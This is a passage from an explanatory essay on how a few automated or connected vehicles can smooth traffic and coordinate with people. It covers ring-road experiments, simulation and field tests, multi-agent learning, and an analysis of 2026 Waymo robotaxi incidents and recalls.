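When the gap to the car ahead is 7 metres or less, the target speed is the average speed. The target is half a metre per second above the average at 18.5 metres, and one metre per second above it at 30 metres or more. The car therefore closes large gaps gradually.

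The table compares the first period that had a wave with the best period under control, so it overstates the typical effect. The 42.5 per cent fuel saving in the first run is the largest of the three. The third run used less fuel under control but let slightly fewer cars through, so smoother traffic does not always move more cars.

The second run shows that smoothing doesn't require automation. *Learning to Car-Follow Using an Inertia-Oriented Driving Technique* (2025) also reports that drivers who took a course in steady driving used less fuel afterwards, with no significant change in average speed. But they left larger gaps, so they took up more of the road.

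The ring also made the controlled car's job easier, because it met the same wave repeatedly and no car could enter, leave or overtake. On an open road, a car meets each wave once, and new waves can start wherever cars merge or change lanes.

### Learning to smooth traffic in simulation

*Flow* (2017) introduced software for studying how a few automated cars could affect traffic on more complicated roads. As *Simulation to Scaled City* (2018) explains, Flow connects a traffic simulator to reinforcement learning programs that train the cars' controllers. If the reward is the average speed of all the vehicles, a controller has an incentive to produce smooth traffic, which an individual driver does not have.

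In these simulations, learned controllers raised average traffic speed by up to 57 per cent when only 4 to 7 per cent of vehicles were automated. On a single-lane ring, a small neural network that used only local information eliminated the waves.

A later simulation used speeds recorded on Interstate 24 in Tennessee. With 4 per cent of cars automated, fuel use fell by more than 15 per cent when the recordings had many waves. The simulation was more realistic than a ring, but it still had only one lane, so no other driver could move into the space an automated car left.

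### A hundred cars in Tennessee

In November 2022, a group of universities called the CIRCLES consortium tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, using 100 cars with modified cruise control. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, which helped fund the project, the aim was to cut energy use in stop-and-go traffic by at least 10 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned controllers in the test, and *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* describes how the teams organised it.

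The test used a stretch of highway equipped to measure traffic. According to *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025), it has 276 cameras on tall poles along 4.2 miles of road. Software turns the video into a path for each vehicle, so the researchers could observe the surrounding drivers as well as the controlled cars.

Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) report in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* that a single controlled car in one of the four lanes reduced both the fluctuations in speed over time and the differences in speed between vehicles. Vanderbilt University's *Real World Research* (2023) reports a preliminary finding that one car could influence up to 20 others around it, roughly the same proportion as on the ring.

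These results show that smoothing can work among drivers who haven't agreed to take part. But neither result measures fuel saved across the highway, so they don't establish that the project met its 10 per cent target or matched the 15 per cent from the simulation.

### The gap that other drivers take

Drivers cutting into the gap are one likely reason for a shortfall on real roads. Stern and colleagues had warned that large gaps might encourage lane changes on multi-lane roads. In the earlier example, the steady car needs up to 25 metres of extra space. A 5-metre car that moves in and leaves 7.6 metres behind it takes up half of that. When the traffic ahead next slows, the steady car runs out of room and has to brake, passing the wave to the cars behind.

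*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) compares 706 cases of people cutting in front of Waymo's automated cars with 3,172 cases of people cutting in front of human drivers. The median gap was 7.58 metres with the automated cars and 9.57 metres with the human drivers. The difference remained among cut-ins at similar speeds.

People may cut in closer because they expect an automated car to brake, much as players in laboratory games exploit a machine that always cooperates. But the Waymo cars weren't trying to smooth traffic, and the study measured how closely people cut in rather than how often. The study supports the explanation but doesn't show how much cut-ins reduced the benefit in Tennessee.

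A controller can keep a smaller gap, but then it can absorb only smaller waves. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) suggests that connected cars, which exchange information by radio, could also respond to the vehicles behind them. Drivers might be less inclined to overtake a car that takes their interests into account. But the paper analyses only a single lane and leaves lane changes to future work.

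### A few bots in a group of people

A few machines can also help people coordinate on tasks other than driving. In 2017, Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis published an experiment with 4,000 people in 230 networks of 20 players each. Each player had to pick one of three colours, so that no two neighbours had the same colour. Players could see only their neighbours' choices, and each group had five minutes. In most of the networks, bots held three of the 20 positions.

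The bots usually chose the colour that clashed with the fewest neighbours, but some versions chose randomly part of the time. Bots that chose randomly 10 per cent of the time and held central positions cut the median time to a solution by 55.6 per cent, from about 232 seconds to 103. They helped most when the problem was hard.

A smaller version of the problem shows why a random choice can help. Suppose four people stand in a row, and neighbours must have different colours. They have chosen red, green, green and red, so the two in the middle clash. If either of them switches to red, they will clash with their other neighbour instead, so neither has a reason to move. If the second person switches anyway, the first now has a reason to change to green, and the row becomes green, red, green, red without anyone needing to see all of it.

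The bots and the controlled car on the ring both used only local information and gave no orders. They changed the situation their neighbours faced, and the neighbours' responses spread the effect. A small minority was enough in both cases, with bots making up 15 per cent of the players and the controlled car about 5 per cent of the cars.

The remedies were opposites, however. The colour groups got stuck because nobody wanted to move, so some randomness helped, while drivers on the ring overreacted and needed a steadier neighbour. The incentives also differed. Everyone in the colour game wanted the same result, so nobody gained by undoing a bot's contribution, whereas a driver who takes the gap a smoothly driven car leaves gains by it, at least briefly.

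Shirado and Christakis (2020) later studied a game with such a conflict in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*. They had 1,024 people in 64 networks decide whether to contribute to a public good. When bots intervened in people's choices of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4 per cent at the start to 79.4 per cent at the end. This worked better than other strategies, including adding bots as players. Drivers can't choose their neighbours so freely, but an automated car can change lanes to join another automated car.

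### Training cars as a team

Cars that communicate can attempt things a single car can't, such as agreeing on which of them will open a gap. Researchers often train them as a team by giving them all the same reward. This makes driving a common-interest game among those cars, although the human drivers around them still have their own aims.

A shared reward makes it hard to tell which car earned it. Suppose one car opens a gap for merging traffic and adds 5 points to the team's reward, while another changes lanes for no reason and subtracts 2. Both cars receive 3 points, so the second may learn to make pointless lane changes. In *Hybrid Differential Reward*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that a single decision also has almost no immediate effect. A car that accelerates at 1 metre per second squared for a tenth of a second gets only 5 millimetres further than one that holds its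 speed. Random changes in the traffic can easily hide such a small difference.

Han and colleagues add a reward for moving the traffic towards a better state and a small bonus for the action itself, such as speeding up. In their simulations, this helped three learning methods. The bonus is crude, since speeding up isn't always cooperative, but other parts of the reward penalise dangerous driving.

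Another remedy is a critic, a program that observes the whole road during training and predicts how much reward the team will collect. If the critic predicts 10 points and the team appears to be heading for 12, the cars become more likely to repeat what they just did. After training, the cars drive without the critic. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion*, use a critic to train cars for a merging bottleneck. They also give the worst results extra weight in the shared reward, so that training focuses on the hardest encounters.

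A third method has each car estimate the value of its own actions, then combines these estimates into a value for the team. *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane-Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (Mu, Zhang and Park, 2026) compares adding the estimates with combining them in a way that depends on the traffic. In both, a higher estimate for one car never lowers the team's total, so each car can pick its own best action without working against the others. The second learned about four times as fast, but the two ended up performing almost equally well.

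### How many cars need to be connected?

Mu and colleagues trained cars to form platoons, in which connected cars drive one behind another. A car that receives the acceleration of the one in front by radio can safely follow 1 second behind it, compared with 1.5 seconds behind a human driver. They simulated 24 vehicles on a three-lane highway and compared the trained cars with two hand-written rules for changing lanes. The table gives the estimated capacity of each lane in vehicles per hour.

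| Share of connected cars | Rule that seeks speed | Rule that seeks platoons | Learned team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 1,440 | 1,454 | 1,457 |
| 37.5% | 1,654 | 1,726 | 1,739 |
| 50% | 1,809 | 1,884 | 1,909 |

Most of the increase came from having more connected cars, however they chose their lanes. When 12.5 per cent of cars were connected, the learned team got 35 per cent of its cars into platoons, compared with 28 per cent under the platoon-seeking rule, but capacity hardly changed. Even at 50 per cent, the team's advantage over that rule was only about 1 per cent. Average speeds were nearly the same under all the methods. The capacity figures are calculated from the cars' speed and spacing, because no new vehicles entered the simulated road.

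Platooning needs a larger share of equipped cars than wave smoothing does. A car can smooth waves on its own, but a connected car gains little from its radio when the car ahead doesn't have one. If one car in eight is connected and the cars are randomly mixed, seven out of eight connected cars will start behind a human driver.

The benefit also depends on how busy the road is. *FORESEE* (2026) reports simulations in which cars used radio information to coordinate lane changes. At 20 vehicles per kilometre in each lane, they averaged 91.7 km/h, compared with 87.2 km/h without cooperation. The difference was not significant when traffic was so light that cars had little to coordinate, or so heavy that they had little room to move.

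### Merges, roundabouts and junctions

Teams can gain more where vehicles' paths cross. *CoopDistill* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a planner that finds an equilibrium for the whole group, like the one Fang had earlier tested on real cars. The planner sets when each connected car speeds up or slows down but keeps it on a fixed path. The researchers trained the cars to suggest corrections, including small sideways movements to make room for others.

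Before using a correction, the program simulates the next few moments with and without it. It accepts the correction only if it predicts no collision involving a connected car and a result for the group at least as good as without the correction. Because the program evaluates the cars' joint plan, it doesn't need to divide the credit between them at the moment of decision. It accepted the learned plan in about 69 per cent of decisions.

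The results below are averages over simulations in which 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of vehicles were connected. A simulation succeeds if every vehicle gets through in time without a collision or other violation.

| Location | Planner alone: success, delay | With learned corrections: success, delay |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | 86.9%, 13.7 s | 100%, 10.3 s |
| Roundabout | 71.7%, 30.0 s | 98.8%, 21.8 s |
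| Junction without lights | 86.9%, 11.5 s | 89.0%, 10.6 s |

With the corrections, every merge and more than 95 per cent of roundabout runs succeeded even when only a quarter of the vehicles were connected. With the planner alone, success at the roundabout fell as the share of connected cars rose, because the cars could wait for each other but couldn't move aside.

The improvement over the best rival was sometimes small. At the roundabout, a method based on bargaining succeeded in 98.3 per cent of runs, with a delay of 22.0 seconds. Fang and colleagues didn't test traffic made up entirely of human drivers, so their results show which way of controlling connected cars works better but don't measure how much time a town would save by introducing them. The simulated human drivers followed fairly simple rules, as they did in the platooning study.

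Measurements from real vehicles are much scarcer. *A Decentralized Time- and Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2019) reports a test in which a connected Audi drove through a merge, a slow zone and a roundabout at the Mcity test track in Michigan. It went 20 per cent further on the same energy and finished the route 17 per cent faster than when a person drove it. The car followed a mathematically optimised speed plan and was not trained as part of a team. A system trained as a team has since run on Interstate 24, but it sets variable speed limits, and drivers decide whether to obey them.

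## What robotaxis on public roads show

Most of the driving evidence so far came from simulators, test tracks and recordings of ordinary traffic. A robotaxi meets drivers, pedestrians and police officers who never agreed to take part in an experiment, and it must respond to whatever they do. The evidence from public roads is messier because nobody controls the conditions, the operator holds most of the data, and people are more likely to film a strange encounter than a smooth one.

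### Fewer crashes

Waymo's failures need to be judged against the size of its service. Rivers (2026) puts the fleet at 4,488 driverless vehicles in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In late 2025, Waymo was providing more than a million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The California State Assembly counts 61.5 million Waymo miles from 2023 onwards.

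Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo claims its driverless cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance, and 82 per cent fewer crashes that injure someone.

These are the company's own comparisons, and they depend on which human drivers it chose. Slow city streets and fast freeways produce different crashes, for example. But the injury figure would have to be wrong by a factor of more than five for the cars to be as dangerous as human drivers. The figure for serious crashes is less certain because such crashes are rare. If human drivers would have had 40 and the robotaxis had two, one more robotaxi crash would lower the reduction from 95 to 92.5 per cent.

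A low crash rate is only weak evidence of cooperation, though. The two hesitant cars in the single-lane example would have an excellent crash record, although they nearly always delay each other needlessly. Crash counts also omit incidents in which a car ignores a police officer but hits nothing.

### Driving into closed lanes

In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly entered freeway lanes that were closed for construction. The fullest account of the early incidents is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Because Waymo owns the cars, such a recall usually means a software update.

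On 11 and 19 April, cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones, six times in all. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. The report attributes these incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

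Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began to resume freeway service on 25 June. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more priority and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all of which had the new software by 29 June.

The problem came back, and Rivers reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. In *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Wilkins (2026) describes how Waymo changed its software on 6 November to keep its cars away from closed lanes, but three more drove into coned-off lanes on 9 November.

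California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere else it offered them, while service on ordinary streets continued. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the areas with freeway service as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On 19 November, Waymo filed two further recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem.

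Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events in the November recall. The events are still serious because people working in those lanes assume that no traffic will come through. But they provide little evidence about cooperation, because cones and signs don't react to an approaching car. The car doesn't have to infer anyone's intentions or negotiate who goes first. It only has to recognize that the lane is closed and stay out of it.

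The incidents do show one way a fleet differs from the same number of human drivers. If the three cars of 5 November are among the eight that Rivers counts, these reports describe 24 incidents, 18 of them on four days. Cars running the same software can make the same mistake at the same place, much as agents built on the same model all avoided the same road when they received the same traffic warning. A road crew may therefore face several confused cars in one shift, whereas a confused human driver would probably have come alone. But a good update to the shared software also corrects every car at once.

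### The traffic break

The incident of 6 November was different because people were actively controlling the traffic. In a traffic break, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, one or more patrol cars join the freeway with their lights on and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a stretch of empty road ahead where crews can remove debris or deal with a crash.

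A driverless Waymo came up to a line of cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where the California Highway Patrol was holding traffic to clear debris. A passenger's video, described by Potter in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, shows the robotaxi edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitating. Officers closed the gap, and the robotaxi eventually returned to the line. Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder.

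This was a failure to coordinate. A planner has to use gaps between ordinary cars, or it would be stuck on the ramp. A gap beside a patrol car that is holding back traffic can be just as wide, but every driver is supposed to stay out of it. The difference is what the officers are trying to do, which a driver has to infer from their lights, their weaving and the fact that everyone else has stopped. Hogan was new to California and had never heard of a traffic break before encountering one, but still slowed down and stayed behind the police.

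The officers, by contrast, had no trouble interpreting the robotaxi's movement. When the car edged forward, which it should not have done, they took this as an attempt to pass and moved to block it.

A developer can't prevent this by programming the car never to go round stopped traffic, because it would then wait behind every double-parked van. Suppose waiting delays the car by 120 seconds, passing an ordinary obstruction causes no delay, and driving through a police hold counts as a loss of 10,000 seconds. Passing is then worthwhile only if the chance of a police hold is below 1.2 per cent. A parked van on a city street will usually meet that test, but a row of patrol cars with flashing lights never should. The software must therefore have misjudged what the patrol cars were doing or given it too little weight. The video can't show which, or whether Waymo had made its cars more assertive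 beforehand.

The traffic break has received more attention than its part in California's decision justifies. A DMV spokesperson said that it "also contributed" to the order, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, but the finding of an imminent hazard rests on the cars' repeated entry into construction zones. Hogan presents the traffic break as a sign that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules, a larger problem for robotaxis. That is a fair reading of the traffic break, but it fits the cars' entry into closed lanes much less well.

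### Signals that stay in force

The second November recall concerns hand signals. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. According to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车* (2026), a Chinese news report on the recall notice, the defect is that a car may stop correctly for an officer's signal but then fail to stay stopped. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

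The car interpreted the gesture correctly but lacked the convention about how long the instruction lasts. A red light stays on for as long as drivers must stop, so a car can check it again at any moment. An officer may raise a hand for two seconds and then turn to face another line of traffic, but the drivers who stopped must remember the instruction and wait until the officer waves them on. If a van then hides the officer, a human driver assumes that the instruction still holds.

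Waymo's cars made a similar mistake with school buses. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or began to stop, then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or folded away its stop arm. Forgetting is a less convincing explanation here, since the lights were still flashing. According to the report, Waymo had designed its system to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, and this may have overridden the requirement to stop for the bus.

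An update in late 2025 was supposed to correct this. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 vehicles into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

| What the car had to respond to | What went wrong | Did it have to coordinate with someone? |
|---|---|---|
| Signs on a closed ramp | Drove past them | No |
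| Cones closing a lane | Drove between them | No |
| Patrol cars holding back traffic | Looked for a way round | Yes |
| An officer's signal to stop | Stopped, then did not stay stopped | Yes |
| A school bus with flashing lights | Stopped, then left too early | Partly, since the law fixes the signal |

In the laboratory, an agent that has mastered one kitchen often fails in another, which suggests that correcting particular cases won't produce general skill. The road evidence is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Robotaxis had trouble with closed lanes and school buses again after updates meant to deal with them, but the updates may still have made mistakes rarer. A count of incidents doesn't show how many closures and buses the cars handled properly.

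California is also trying to make some of these encounters easier for the cars. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let officials electronically close an area to automated vehicles during an emergency. Cars inside must leave, no others may enter, and a company can have its permit restricted or suspended if its cars don't comply.

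With such a message, the car doesn't have to interpret anybody. The message also carries a penalty, so it isn't cheap talk. It should work well for a fire or a flood that closes several streets for hours. It seems less suited to a traffic break, which moves along the road and may be over in minutes, or to a single officer who steps into a junction when the lights fail, so the car still has to understand people in those cases.

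### Reading a car that hesitates

Ordinary encounters rarely lead to a recall, so studying them requires other evidence. Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023), in *The Halting Problem*, analysed videos people had uploaded of Waymo and Tesla self-driving cars. They found cars that failed to yield to others and cars that failed to go when somebody had yielded to them.

The second mistake is failing to move when another driver yields. A driver who slows to let a robotaxi through loses some time and expects it to go. If it stays put, the driver has to decide whether it is waiting, confused or about to start, and may give up and go just as the robotaxi finally moves. Braking early makes a human driver's intention clear, but it is less useful when the robotaxi doesn't act on it.

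Uploaded videos can show that such mistakes occur and how they unfold in detail, but not how often they occur, because people choose which clips to share. The same caution applies to clips of robotaxis blocking each other or sitting at a green light. A stall at a green light also may not involve another road user.

### When robotaxis meet each other

Robotaxis from different companies are separately trained agents, like those that failed to coordinate in Hanabi. The closest well-documented case of such a failure between real vehicles is the intersection standoff that Fang and colleagues recorded. Both cars ran the same company's software, so sharing a design wasn't enough to determine which should go first.

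There is a simple reason why cars that cope with people might stall with each other. Human drivers get impatient, and a cautious car can rely on that. Suppose two cars are waiting at a junction, and each second a person starts to move with probability 0.3 and a cautious robotaxi with probability 0.05. If exactly one moves, the standoff ends. If both move, they brake and try again. A person and a robotaxi resolve it with probability

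0.3 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.32

each second, or in about 3 seconds on average. For two robotaxis the probability is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and the average wait is more than 10 seconds. If both instead wait for exactly the same fixed time before trying, they will start together and stop together indefinitely.

These figures are invented, but they show how a company could test its cars thoroughly among human drivers and never notice the problem, because the person did most to end each standoff. As robotaxis become more common, they will more often meet cars that don't do this. The remedy could be as simple as some randomness in the timing, which also helped the bots in the colour-matching game, or a common rule about who goes first. The prediction that separately trained cars will block each other is plausible and has some support from a single test, but nobody has yet counted how often different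 companies' cars meet or measured how long they take to pass.

### Do people take advantage of cautious cars?

In laboratory games, people exploit machines they expect to cooperate, and Soni and Fox warned that pedestrians could bring an always-yielding vehicle to a standstill in the same way. People haven't exploited robotaxis to that extent. One service completes more than a million rides a month in two urban areas, so its cars can get through traffic even though people there have had plenty of time to learn how they behave.

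That doesn't rule out people sometimes exploiting the cars. Waymo's vehicles may yield less reliably than the one in the warning, and few pedestrians would risk an injury to test whether a car will yield.

The smaller gaps that drivers leave when they cut in front of Waymo's cars may be a milder form of exploitation. But Waymo's cars might leave different gaps to begin with, or drivers might cut in closer because they trust the cars to react quickly, without meaning to take advantage of them. The laboratory finding is therefore compatible with behavior on the road but has not been confirmed there.

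The cut-in figures also don't show whether it matters that people can recognise the car as automated. A Waymo both looks and drives differently from an ordinary car, and separating the two effects requires cars that look the same and differ only in who is driving. Waymo already has suitable vehicles, since according to Potter it has continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. If those specialists drove by hand for part of each trip, other drivers would see the same robotaxi throughout. Any difference from ordinary cars in how closely people cut in during the manual part would then be due mainly to the robotaxi's appearance.
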